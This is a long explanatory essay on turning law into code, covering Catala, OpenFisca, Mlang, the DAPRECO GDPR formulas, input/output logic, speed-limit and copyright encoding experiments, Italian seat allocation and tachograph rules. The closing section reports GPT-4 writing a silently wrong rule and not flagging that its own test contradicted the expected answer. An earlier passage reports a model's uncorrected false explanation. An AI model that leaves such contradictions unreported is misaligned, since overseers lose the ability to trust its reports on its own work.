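Research on automated reasoning also uses Catala programs. *DueList* (2026) presents a method for reasoning about lists in solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Some of its test problems come from Catala encodings of French law, including a custody score for family benefits, the income brackets for housing benefits, and a rule on whether children can inherit.

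### OpenFisca and PolicyEngine

OpenFisca is the French government's free Python model of taxes and benefits. Websites use it to estimate what a household might owe or receive, but it was not designed to issue tax bills. It covers the whole system but, as Merigoux and colleagues pointed out in 2020, it omits some unusual cases and its results are not legally binding. PolicyEngine has a similar role in the United States, where people use it to estimate the effects of tax and benefit reforms. According to Bae, experts maintain its rules by hand for several tax years and check them against TAXSIM, an established calculator of American taxes.

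Python makes these models easier to build and extend, since far more people know it than know Catala. But the programmer has to arrange the exceptions, and the code is separate from the legal text. Python is still a reasonable choice for estimating what a reform would cost the treasury, because a mistake about one-child families overseas will hardly change the national total. Catala makes more sense for software that decides what each family receives, because the same mistake matters a great deal to a family in Guadeloupe whose benefit depends on the rule.

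### What the French administration uses in 2026

Neither the income tax nor family benefits had moved to Catala by early 2026. In March, Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reported two completed proofs of concept with the DGFiP and the national family benefits fund, CNAF. An agency may still need years to turn a proof of concept into a system it can rely on.

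The systems that Catala would have to replace are very large. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) lists M and C as the languages of the income tax, and puts CNAF's benefits software at 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a business language from around 1960. The family-benefits program in Catala is far smaller, but CNAF's software also handles many other benefits and tasks.

Mlang has come closer to everyday use because it keeps the DGFiP's existing rules and replaces only the software around them. In 2020 its developers announced that the DGFiP had formally approved the change and expected Mlang to process all French returns within a few years. The software company OCamlPro lists a production-ready version among its projects, and the *MLanguage / mlang* entry on code.gouv.fr, the government's software catalogue, shows continuing updates. It is unclear whether Mlang has replaced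 the old compiler for real tax bills yet. Either way, the income tax rules are still written in M, a language from 1990 that was never meant to mirror the statute.

### Dutch insolvency law, with a language model for the inputs

Taxes and benefits suit Catala because most of their conditions are numbers, dates and family relationships. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) tests the language on a rule whose terms are much more open to interpretation. Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act lets an insolvency practitioner, who takes control of a bankrupt debtor's assets, undo certain earlier transactions. The transaction must have been a voluntary legal act that left the creditors worse off, and it can be undone only if the debtor knew or should have known that it would. If the other party gave something in return, the same knowledge test applies to that party too.

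In their example, a director sells the company car to himself a few months before the company goes bankrupt. Instead of paying, he deducts the price from a loan he says he made to the company. The company had no duty to sell, and the director recovers his claim in full while the other creditors get less than they are owed. Because the sale took place within a year of the bankruptcy, the law presumes that those involved knew of the harm unless they show otherwise.

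Boven and colleagues wrote the structure of the rule in Catala by hand, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar, whereas other researchers have had language models write the Catala code. Boven and colleagues again had to make small decisions, such as where a one-year period ends if it runs back from 29 February (they chose 28 February). The program takes voluntariness, harm to creditors and knowledge as true-or-false inputs rather than defining them in code. A language model supplies these answers after reading the facts, with or without similar judgments from a collection of 846 Dutch decisions. The model also extracts the plainer facts, including the dates of the transaction and the bankruptcy, so it supplies all the inputs. Catala then works out whether the practitioner can undo the transaction.

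The researchers tested three language models on ten cases not used to build the system. Each model led to the correct verdict in six or seven cases. Giving the models earlier judgments to read made no clear difference to the scores, though it gave them real cases to cite. In one dispute, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same judgment to support opposite conclusions about whether the creditors had suffered harm.

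The models were by far the least accurate on conditions about knowledge. When they marked one as met, they were right at most 16% of the time, compared with 60% to 88% for voluntariness and harm. Ten cases are too few to rank the models, and most came from a law journal that selects notable, often difficult, disputes. Practitioners usually settle routine claims out of court, so there are no public judgments on those claims to test the models against. The study also did not ask a language model to decide the same cases without Catala, so its scores don't measure how much the encoded rule helped.

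The encoded rule worked correctly in one of the cases that ended in a wrong verdict. The transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009, but the Mistral model wrote that they were within a year of each other and that the law therefore presumed knowledge. Catala compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption. The verdict was still wrong because all three models had found the debtor's knowledge unproven, while the court treated it as established because the debtor had not properly disputed it. Nobody corrected Mistral's explanation, so a practitioner who read it would have seen a presumption that Catala had rejected.

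## The GDPR as a set of obligations and permissions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mostly tells organisations what they must, may and must not do with information about people, whereas French tax and benefit rules mostly end in a sum of money. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) presents 966 formulas that encode the regulation's provisions: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. Robaldo wrote the formulas in about four months. His software let him select a passage of the law, fill in a formula for it and save the result in LegalRuleML with a link to the passage.

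A single paragraph of the GDPR can need several formulas. Article 12(7) allows organisations to add standard icons to the privacy information they give people, and requires any icons shown electronically to be machine-readable. DAPRECO encodes the first rule as a permission and the second as an obligation. An organisation can break the obligation, so the encoding has to distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen.

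### Commands are neither true nor false

In textbook logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "Close the door" is neither true nor false, so by this definition it cannot be part of an argument. Yet anyone told to close all the doors can work out that they should close this one. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described this puzzle, now called Jørgensen's dilemma, in 1937.

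Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has mostly assigned truth values to norms. Its standard version writes "it is obligatory that p" as O(p) and counts this as true if p holds in every ideal world. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) objects that people can obey a norm, break it or judge it by another norm, but it makes no sense to call it true. O(p) could instead be read as a report of what some legal code demands, which can be true, but then the logic needs a way to represent the code itself.

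### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic represents each norm in a legal code as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires when that condition holds. The pair has no truth value. The logic takes facts as input and outputs the requirements they trigger. It does not output the facts themselves as requirements, so a data breach can trigger duties without becoming obligatory.

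Five rules derive new pairs from old ones. Here they are with an invented shop's duties after a data breach:

```
Strengthen the input  (breach, notify)
                      gives (breach and weekend, notify)

Weaken the output     (breach, notify and record)
                      gives (breach, record)

Join outputs          (breach, notify), (breach, record)
                      give (breach, notify and record)

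Join inputs           (theft, notify), (leak, notify)
                      give (theft or leak, notify)

Chain                 (breach, investigate),
                      (breach and investigate, report)
                      give (breach, report)
```

Joining inputs helps when the shop knows that somebody either stole or leaked the data but doesn't know which. The simplest version of the logic has only the first three rules, and Makinson and van der Torre define stronger versions by adding one or both of the others.

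DAPRECO applies its pairs in two stages. Constitutive rules first turn plain facts into legal ones, for example by classifying an intrusion as a data breach. The obligations and permissions then take these legal facts as input. Makinson and van der Torre also distinguish weak permission, which covers whatever a code does not forbid, from strong permission, which covers only what the code explicitly grants and what follows from that. DAPRECO's 76 permissions are explicit grants, like the one for icons.

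### An unwanted duty to eat

Chaining can produce duties that nobody intended. *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning* (Parent and van der Torre, 2014) uses an example from the philosopher John Broome: you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. Chaining these rules produces an unconditional duty to eat heartily, which applies even to people who never exercise. This is a mistake because the second duty depends on actually exercising, while chaining requires only a duty to exercise.

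Parent and van der Torre's repair keeps the first duty in the conclusion:

```
Chain       (a, x), (a and x, y)   give   (a, y)
Aggregate   (a, x), (a and x, y)   give   (a, x and y)
```

You now ought to exercise and eat heartily, and eating heartily without exercising does not satisfy that. The repair works only if the logic also stops allowing outputs to be weakened, because weakening would turn "exercise and eat heartily" back into "eat heartily". Parent and van der Torre therefore allow an output to be replaced only by a logically equivalent one. The drawback is that the rule "notify the authority and record the breach" no longer yields a separate duty to record the breach. An encoder who wants that duty has to write it as its own rule.

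### Events as objects

A pair such as (breach, notify) does not specify who notifies whom, or how quickly. DAPRECO adds these details through reification, which treats an event or state as a named object. The expression `Communicate'(n, x, y, i)` gives the name n to an event in which x communicates information i to y. Other expressions can then describe n. For example, `nonDelayed(n)` means the communication is prompt, and `RexistAtTime(n, t)` means it really takes place at time t.

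A formula that lacks `RexistAtTime` describes an event without claiming that it happens. Robaldo and colleagues illustrate this with "John wishes to be blond", where the wish exists but John may not be blond. The same distinction is necessary for duties, because a rule has to describe a notification before anyone sends it, and even if no one ever does.

One duty in the GDPR can depend on another. Under Article 17(2), a controller (an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) that has published data it must now erase must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased too. To express this dependency, DAPRECO treats the state of being under an obligation as an object with its own name. Each obligation and permission has a companion constitutive rule that records this state. These companion rules make up 347 of the 619 constitutive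 rules, so the large total does not mean that the GDPR is mostly definitions.

### A breach notice, from text to verdict

Article 33(1) requires a controller to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The duty does not apply if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A notice sent after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay.

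Robaldo and colleagues print their formula for the next paragraph, which requires a processor (a firm that handles data for a controller) to tell the controller about a breach. On the same pattern, and in simplified notation, Article 33(1) might become:

```
IF    AwareOf'(a, y, b)  and  RexistAtTime(a, t1)
      and DataBreach(b, z)  and  PersonalData(z, w)
      and Controller(y, z)
      and naf( exceptionUnlikelyRisk(b) )

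THEN OBLIGATORY
      Communicate'(n, y, authority, allInfoAbout(b))
      and RexistAtTime(n, t2)  and  nonDelayed(n)
      and t1 <= t2 <= t1 + 72 hours
```

In the first line, controller y becomes aware of event b at time t1. In the next two, b is a breach of data z, z is about person w, and y controls z. The term `naf` stands for negation as failure, which the British Nationality Act program also used. With it, the duty arises unless the program can prove that the breach is unlikely to cause a risk. The output describes the notification n that y must send, and its last line sets the deadline.

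Suppose an online shop in Ghent confirms at 10:00 on Monday 2 March 2026 that a stranger has copied its customer file, and notifies the authority at 9:00 on Friday 6 March. A constitutive rule classifies the copying as a data breach. The facts do not show that the breach is harmless, so the exception does not apply and the shop has a duty to notify by 10:00 on Thursday. The program finds no notification in the shop's records before that deadline, so it reports a violation. The shop notified the authority 95 hours after becoming aware of the breach, 23 hours late.

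DAPRECO only stores the formulas, so reaching this verdict requires a separate reasoning program. *Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021) presents one built on SHACL, a language for checking data against constraints. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates simpler input/output logics into true-or-false problems that standard solvers can handle.

The 72-hour limit is the easy part of the rule. The formula leaves out "where feasible", so its verdict would be wrong if the shop could not have notified the authority any sooner. A person must also judge whether `nonDelayed` holds. If a programmer deleted that condition and kept the 72 hours, the program would find that a shop had complied even if it had everything ready on Monday and waited until Thursday morning for no reason. Deciding when the 72 hours start also takes judgment, because they run from when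 the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022) consider a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

Courts can also disagree about what counts as a data breach. Robaldo and colleagues imagine an Italian court that treats all unauthorised access as a breach, a French court that makes an exception for security tests, and a Spanish court that also requires the access to result from a breach of security. DAPRECO can store all three readings and mark them as mutually exclusive. If the "stranger" in Ghent was a consultant testing the shop's defences, the Italian reading leads to a violation and the French one does not.

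The rules for reporting data breaches may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and, as LexBlog (2025) explained, requiring notice only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. The Council of the EU also backed 96 hours in October 2026. But according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the 72-hour deadline remains in force.

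Changing 72 to 96 in the formula would take seconds, and the shop's notice would then be on time. Encoding the new threshold would need more care. At present, a breach that nobody has assessed triggers the duty, because the program cannot prove that it is harmless. If an encoder added "likely to cause a high risk" as an ordinary condition, an unassessed breach would no longer trigger the duty. A company could then appear compliant by never assessing its breaches.

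### A fence, a dog and a broken rule

The shop in Ghent has missed its deadline, but it still has to notify the authority and now has to explain the delay as well. Logicians call a duty that arises when somebody violates another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Makinson and van der Torre explain the difficulty with two rules for a holiday cottage, adapted from a 1996 paper by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, who had also worked on the British Nationality Act program:

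```
(always, no fence and no dog)
(dog, fence and warning sign)
```

When the owner gets a dog anyway, the second rule requires a fence and a warning sign. But weakening the output of the first rule gives a duty to have no fence, and strengthening its input makes that duty apply even when there is a dog. The owner therefore must have a fence and must not have one.

Standard deontic logic can fail more severely. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) tested it on the GDPR's requirements that personal data be processed lawfully and that controllers erase data processed unlawfully. The test also included a duty to keep lawfully processed data and a case in which somebody had processed data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, these statements are contradictory, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction in classical logic, including a duty to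 kill the boss of a company.

Makinson and van der Torre solve this by setting aside just enough rules to make the remaining requirements compatible with the facts. Since there is a dog, the program sets aside the rule that forbids a dog. The remaining rule requires a fence and a warning sign, which is the sensible answer. A program that has to report the violation must also check the facts against the full set of rules.

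Makinson and van der Torre acknowledged that this method's results can depend on whether a drafter writes one rule or two. If "no fence" and "no dog" are separate rules, the program could keep either "no fence" or the rule that requires a fence, which gives two conflicting answers. Splitting the rule can also help. If "no fence and no dog" is the cottage's only rule, the program sets it aside once there is a dog, so the owner may put up a fence too. If the rule is split, the ban on fences would still apply. Makinson and van der Torre considered splitting rules in advance but thought it looked "suspiciously like hacking". Legislators don't choose between one sentence and two with these consequences in mind, so an encoder who splits or combines rules could change the law without noticing.

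A duty that arises on violation is also easy to confuse with an exception. Li, Yu and van der Torre illustrate the difference in *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* with Prakken and Sergot's original rules, which forbid a fence, require one if there is a cliff, and require any fence to be white. A white fence beside a cliff is therefore allowed, but a white fence anywhere else still breaks the first rule. If an encoder confuses the two and models "late, with reasons" as an exception to the 72-hour deadline, every late notice that gives a reason counts as lawful, however poor the reason.

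A program that monitors what people or machines have done needs contrary-to-duty obligations because it will regularly encounter violations, though a program that only plans lawful conduct might not need them. For example, an AI agent that has just emailed a customer file to the wrong company needs instructions on what the law requires it to do next. Contradictory instructions would not help, nor would a report saying only that it should not have sent the email.

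### Ranking the rules instead

The computer scientist Guido Governatori, a co-editor of LegalRuleML, and his colleagues developed another approach called defeasible deontic logic. Its rules hold by default, and a separate ranking decides which rule wins when two conflict. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) uses Regorous, a compliance checker based on this logic, to model the GDPR's grounds for processing data. In simplified form:

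```
ban:                        =>  [FORBIDDEN] Process
consent:   Consent          =>  [PERMITTED] Process
contract:  Contract         =>  [PERMITTED] Process
vital:     VitalInterests   =>  [PERMITTED] Process

consent > ban      contract > ban      vital > ban
```

This has the same structure as the LegalRuleML model of Australia's credit law. To add another ground, the encoder writes one rule and one ranking, without changing the ban.

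DAPRECO instead names each exception inside the general rule, as the Imperial group did. In one rule, consent makes processing lawful unless an exception for children applies. Another rule triggers that exception when the person is under 16, though member states may lower the age to as little as 13. Robaldo and colleagues imagine that France chooses 14. Their default rule sets the age at 16 unless an exception applies, and their French rule sets it at 14. But the French rule, as printed, never triggers the exception that would switch off the default, so a reasoning program would conclude that the age in France is both 16 and 14 unless somebody added that trigger.

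Robaldo and colleagues argue that legislation doesn't need anything more complex, because the encoder usually knows which rule overrides which. That is reasonable for a finished text, but when exceptions are added later, the encoder has to go back and edit the general rules, which Catala avoids. Ranking the rules also avoids most of this editing, though an encoder can forget to add a ranking.

Governatori and Antonino Rotolo also introduced an operator for duties on violation, written ⊗. It could express the breach notice roughly like this:

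```
breach  =>  [OBLIGATORY] notify_in_time ⊗ notify_late_with_reasons
```

The first duty applies from the start, and the second takes effect if the controller violates the first. Because the encoder states the order, the program does not have to search for a compatible set of rules. This approach suits Article 33(1), which indicates what should follow a missed deadline. It is less useful when the two duties come from different laws and nobody has considered them together.

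### Who can check the formulas?

Reification makes even simple sentences long. Robaldo and colleagues use the example of a rule that anybody who is blond or has no tie on must leave the room. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

```
for every x and t:
  ( there exist eo, en, eb, ew, t1 such that
      RexistAtTime(eo, t) and or'(eo, en, eb)
      and blond'(eb, x) and not'(en, ew)
      and wearing'(ew, x, t1) and tie(t1),
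    there exists el such that
      RexistAtTime(el, t) and leave'(el, x, room) )
  is an obligation
```

Robaldo and colleagues consider such formulas easier to read and correct than nested ones. That may be true for logicians, but Wiles (2026) concluded that "no lawyer will ever write" the formula about ties. The conclusion appears in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which reimplements the core of the logic, partly to govern an imaginary robot guard dog.

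A harder test is whether lawyers can find mistakes in the formulas. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) converted all 966 formulas into a temporal logic and examined several articles closely, starting with Article 7(1), which the DAPRECO team had used to illustrate its method of checking formulas with legal experts. Article 7(1) requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In DAPRECO's formula, this duty arises only if the person consents at the moment the processing takes place. If a customer consents in January and a shop uses her data in March, the formula does not require the shop to be able to demonstrate her consent.

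Temporal logic makes the correction easy to see:

```
GiveConsent(...)         consent at the moment of processing
ONCE GiveConsent(...)    consent at that moment or earlier
```

The published formula for Article 6(1)(a), on when consent makes processing lawful, seems to have the same fault, because it uses a single time t for both the consent and the processing. Reading `GiveConsent` as a lasting state could fix this, but Hublet and colleagues found no documentation of what DAPRECO's terms mean and had to infer it from how the formulas used them. They think the experts missed the mistake partly because this documentation was missing and partly because the notation for time was too complex even for experts.

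Hublet and colleagues had no lawyers on their team, so their corrections need legal review too. They used their software to confirm that a program could enforce the corrected Article 7(1) by blocking any processing for which the system cannot demonstrate earlier consent. They recommend that a lawyer and a technical expert write such rules together, as the Catala team does, and agree on a written meaning for every term before writing the formulas.

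Other researchers have used simpler languages and encoded less of the law. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) uses Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog, to find violations in consent forms. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) uses eFLINT, a language for norms, to decide whether a system may process data. Under one of its rules, a legal basis "holds when" the controller relies on consent and every person concerned has given it. A data protection officer could probably check that rule after an hour's training. It does not cover a duty that depends on another duty, as in Article 17(2), which DAPRECO can express. But for software that only decides whether to release a customer's file, a rule the officer can check is more useful than the ability to express such duties.

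## Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Hublet and colleagues found mistakes in DAPRECO by reading one team's formulas closely. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti instead gave one rule to many programmers to find out how much of an encoding comes from the person who writes it. They chose speed limits, which have hardly any open texture because the limit and the speed are both numbers.

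The 52 programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy where three of the four researchers taught. Each student received a file of realistic speed limits and an hour-long record of a commuter's speed from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius. Working alone, they had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

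The three groups received different instructions. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another had to implement the law's intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains as tolerating minor infractions. The third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and the researchers also explained it aloud.

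All the programs ran on the same data, but the number of tickets they gave the driver ranged from zero to, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports, one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs by students who followed the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would.

### Eight tickets or one

A short invented example shows how this can happen. A sensor records a car's speed once a second in a 30 mph zone:

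```
second    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10  11  12
mph      29  31  32  31  30  29  31  36  37  36  31  29
```

Two programmers encode the limit as follows:

```
A   one ticket for each reading above 30
B   one ticket for each unbroken run of readings above 35
```

Program A finds three readings above 30 in seconds 2 to 4 and five more in seconds 7 to 11, so it issues eight tickets. Program B allows the driver an extra 5 mph and treats continuous speeding as a single offence, so it finds one offence, in seconds 8 to 10, and issues one ticket.

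Both programs also behave in ways their programmers probably did not intend. If the sensor took two readings a second, program A would issue about 16 tickets for the same driving. If the driver had slowed to 35 mph in second 9, program B would find two separate runs and issue two tickets, so slowing down would have added a ticket.

The students faced the same choices. An officer with a radar gun usually takes one reading, so legislators had never needed to decide how many offences to count in a minute of speeding. Shay and colleagues also asked whether a longer period of speeding should count as a more serious offence.

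Officers commonly ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the speed limit, although the limit includes no allowance. Some leniency is practical, because hills pushed the Prius over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it. After the experiment, the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

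The later article *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators write many laws expecting patchy and lenient enforcement. A program that catches every violation therefore changes the law's effect even if it applies the text perfectly. The article proposes that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should keep human judgment at another. For example, a camera could record speeding while an officer decides whether to issue a ticket. This would allow for leniency, but somebody would still have to decide whether the camera should report eight offences or one.

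### Do lawyers agree with each other?

The West Point students had no legal training, so their disagreement might show only that programmers should not encode law alone. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of people with legal training. In late 2020, three research assistants on an Australian encoding project separately translated parts of the Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a language based on Governatori's defeasible deontic logic.

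In the first week, the coders did not talk to each other while they encoded the exceptions that allow people to use copyright works for purposes such as study, parody and news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names and definitions for the key terms, then separately encoded the sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common, both before and after tidying the code, for example by putting every term in the present tense.

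| Average overlap between coders | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Agreeing on terms seems to have helped, although there were only three coders and they worked on different sections each week. People would be expected to use the same terms after meeting to choose them, so the rules are a better test of agreement. Most of the rules still differed after the meeting and the tidying.

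But two programs can contain different rules and still encode the same law. *ICAIL 2021*, a practitioner's review of the conference where the team presented the study, objects that the researchers compared how the code looked rather than how it behaved. In Turnip, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, with the same result. The review argues that the researchers should have given the coders an intended reading of each section and tested whether their programs followed it.

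This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but some of the differences affected the meaning. The Act lists five matters to which people "shall" have regard when judging whether a use for research or study is fair. One coder entered these as ordinary facts instead of obligations, which leaves no duty to breach. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it in two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single condition could lose a distinction that matters in law.

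### Which deputies did Italy elect?

*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing code by comparing results. Coppola, a computer scientist at the University of Udine, applied three readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes from the 2022 general election and checked who would have entered the Chamber of Deputies under each.

The law first sets how many of the 245 proportional seats each coalition or independent list wins nationally, then spreads those seats over 27 constituencies. A party whose votes in a constituency entitle it to 2.6 seats receives two immediately. Any seats left over go to the parties with the largest decimal parts, except that a party that already has its full national total cannot receive one. An earlier analysis by Crafa had shown that the law does not specify the order of these steps across constituencies.

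To see why the order matters, suppose two parties are each still owed one seat nationally, and two constituencies each have one seat left over. The parties' decimal parts are:

```
           Red    Blue
North      0.6    0.4
South      0.7    0.3
```

If officials deal with North first, Red wins the seat there and reaches its national total, so the seat in South goes to Blue. If they start with South, Red wins there and Blue wins in North. Each party gets one seat either way, but different candidates enter parliament.

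Italian officials follow another reading, under which the order of the constituencies makes no difference. They hand out the leftover seats in every constituency without updating the national totals, then correct any surplus. Red gets both seats, which is one too many, and gives up the seat in North because its decimal part was smaller there.

Using the real votes, Coppola found that the reading that completes constituencies one at a time elected different people depending on the order in which it took them. Reversing the official order replaced six deputies with six others. A thousand random orders produced 560 different outcomes, and 29% of the orders left one or two seats that no party could fill. Even in the official order, this reading elected four people who did not win under the officials' method. A third reading, which resembles an Italian law from 1993, left two seats empty, a fault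 that had also occurred in the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2001.

The 560 outcomes measure how much freedom the text leaves, not the danger at the next election, since no election office would choose its order at random. Coppola calls a reading "algorithmically admissible" if it carries out exactly the operations in the text and settles only what the text leaves open. He does not claim that all three readings are lawful. A court would also consider the rest of the statute, its history, established practice and the constitution. It might well accept only the officials' method, since the law includes a step for correcting surpluses and one of the other readings never produces a surplus.

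So legal expertise may settle this dispute, but not through a closer reading of the provision. Official manuals and habit determine which method is used today. Elsewhere, the officials' practice even departs from the wording. The statute requires one calculation to include the votes of "all the lists", but the official worksheets include only lists that qualified for seats. An encoder who followed the words exactly would get figures that differ from the election office's.

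### Lorry drivers and their weekly rest

An EU regulation from 2006 limits how long lorry and bus drivers may drive and sets how long they must rest. Software checks their compliance using data from the tachograph, a device in the vehicle that records driving and rest. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, Borges and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the regulation is often not clear enough for software to check compliance with it.

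Part of the trouble is grammar. In the English version, a driver "shall have taken" a new daily rest within 24 hours of the end of the previous one. Read literally, this means the new rest must also finish within the 24 hours. A driver who obeyed this could never take the compulsory weekly rest, which lasts longer than a day. Jespersen and colleagues think the driver only has to begin the rest in time. The Portuguese version only requires the driver to take a rest within each 24 hours, so a programmer's reading may depend on which official translation they use.

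The rules on weekly rest are harder to fix by interpreting them generously. A week runs from Monday to Sunday, and a rest that falls in two weeks can count toward either of them but not both. Suppose a driver takes no weekly rest until midday on Sunday, then rests until the following Saturday. If the software counts this rest toward the first week, the driver appears to have taken no weekly rest in the second and gets a fine, despite resting for almost all of it.

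If the driver then takes another rest from Sunday to Saturday, it can count toward the second week, and the violation moves to the third. The driver can keep postponing the violation for a year, after which the employer may delete the earliest records. By then nobody can prove that the driver missed a rest at the start.

Jespersen and colleagues argue that when a law meant for automatic enforcement is unclear, programmers end up deciding what is legal. They want legislators to write such laws with mathematical precision, and software firms to prove that their programs follow them. They worked on a research project funded by a company that makes legal software for road transport, so the proposal suits their sponsor. They also consider making the algorithm itself the law. They acknowledge that drivers could then contest a fine only by contesting the law, and that few people apart from programmers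 could read it. Governments that publish coded law have had to decide whether the code or the written text should have authority.

More precise drafting would help with weekly rest, but it cannot settle questions that have not occurred to the drafters. A speed limit is already precise, and the 52 programs still gave different results, mostly because of matters that the legislators had not mentioned.

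### Interpretation by programmers and by officials

Many scholars conclude from cases like these that encoding is a form of interpretation. If a text allows several programs that give different results, the text alone does not determine which one the programmer should write. Whoever chooses is doing part of a judge's work, usually without a judge's training and without having to give reasons. Encoders used to treat their work largely as literal translation, but Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, describe researchers questioning this and adopting interpretive methods.

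The best reply is that officials were already making such choices, and encoding makes them visible. Police officers decided how much speeding to ignore, and election officials decided how to hand out leftover seats. Coppola points out that lawyers can easily miss the gap in the electoral law because each clause is clear by itself. The gap appears only when somebody tries to carry out every step.

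This reply is right about the officials but overestimates how much the code reveals. Any one of the 52 programs would have looked like a plain statement of the speed limit on its own. The researchers could see the programmers' choices because they had all 52 to compare, but an agency normally commissions only one program. Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session where Shay and colleagues presented their work, gave the example of TurboTax. Its programmers made many judgments about tax law, and the US tax authority has accepted them more or less without question. Encoders therefore need to record the alternatives they rejected, because the finished program contains only the one they chose.

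Of the remedies, checking a program against independent official records has the best evidence. When Coppola first compared his results with the names of the real deputies, the mismatches led him to three mistakes in code that all three readings share. One of them had moved about two dozen seats to the wrong local districts. He corrected the mistakes using the official minutes of the count before comparing the three readings. With the officials' method, the final program matched the real deputies in 389 of 391 seats. The other two are among four seats that the Chamber's elections committee began investigating in July 2025. In one of these cases, the regional minutes gave the same percentages twice with different values. But few laws have records this detailed, and, as with Mlang, matching the official results does not show that those results are lawful.

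The evidence for agreeing on terms beforehand is weaker and comes from the three Australian coders. Agreement makes different people's code easier to combine, but they can agree on a term and all be wrong about it. The review of their study recommends writing down how the program should behave before anyone encodes the rule, then testing the program. Shay and colleagues also recommended a written specification and rigorous testing. A single test requiring one ticket for the 12-second drive would have caught program A, provided someone with the authority to decide had chosen one ticket as the right answer.

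Jespersen and colleagues favour mathematical proof, which can guard against bugs that lead to unjust fines. As with Catala's compiler, though, a proof can't guard against a misreading of the law. Programs A and B could each be proved correct against its own specification, and the driver would still get eight tickets from one program and a single ticket from the other.

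## Rules written by language models, tested on Korean company records

Encoding law by hand is slow, as the Catala and DAPRECO teams found. A language model can draft the rules in minutes, but someone still has to check them. Usually a researcher reads the law, writes down the expected answers and counts how many the program matches. This method counts a wrong answer as correct when the researcher and the program misread the law in the same way.

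In November 2026 Bae, an engineering researcher in South Korea with no legal training, released LexTemporis, a collection of tests that avoids this problem. It compares encoded rules with records, mainly the annual reports of Korean companies, made by people who had never seen Bae's reading of the law.

### The manager's secretary

In an early experiment in January 2024, Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into the input/output logic behind DAPRECO. He ran the code, told the model when he thought an answer was wrong, and accepted a version of each rule. While preparing his 2026 paper, he found that three of the four accepted translations were silent errors, meaning they ran and looked right but stated a different rule from the English.

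One of the rules was that if a manager has a duty to do something, his secretary has a duty to write it in his agenda. After three rounds, GPT-4 had produced this program, shown here in simplified notation:

```
manager_duties = { attend meeting, review reports,
                   conduct evaluation }

manager_must(manager, action):
    is action in manager_duties?

rule(manager, action, secretary):
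    if manager_must(manager, action)
    then secretary must write action in the agenda
    else secretary has no duty
```

GPT-4 also wrote three tests, each with a comment giving the expected answer:

| Test | Expected answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| John, attend meeting, Alice | Alice has a duty | Alice has a duty |
| Mike, sign documents, Sarah | No duty | No duty |
| Dave, review reports, Laura | No duty, because Dave is not a manager | Laura has a duty |

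The function `manager_must` receives a name but never uses it. It only looks for the action in a single list, so anyone who reviews reports would create work for Laura. The program also doesn't check that Laura is Dave's secretary.

John's and Mike's tests would pass whether or not the program checked who was a manager. Dave's test can reveal the fault because a correct program would give a different answer. GPT-4 had written that test with the correct expected answer, but the program's output contradicted that answer. GPT-4 did not flag the contradiction, and Wiles did not notice it.

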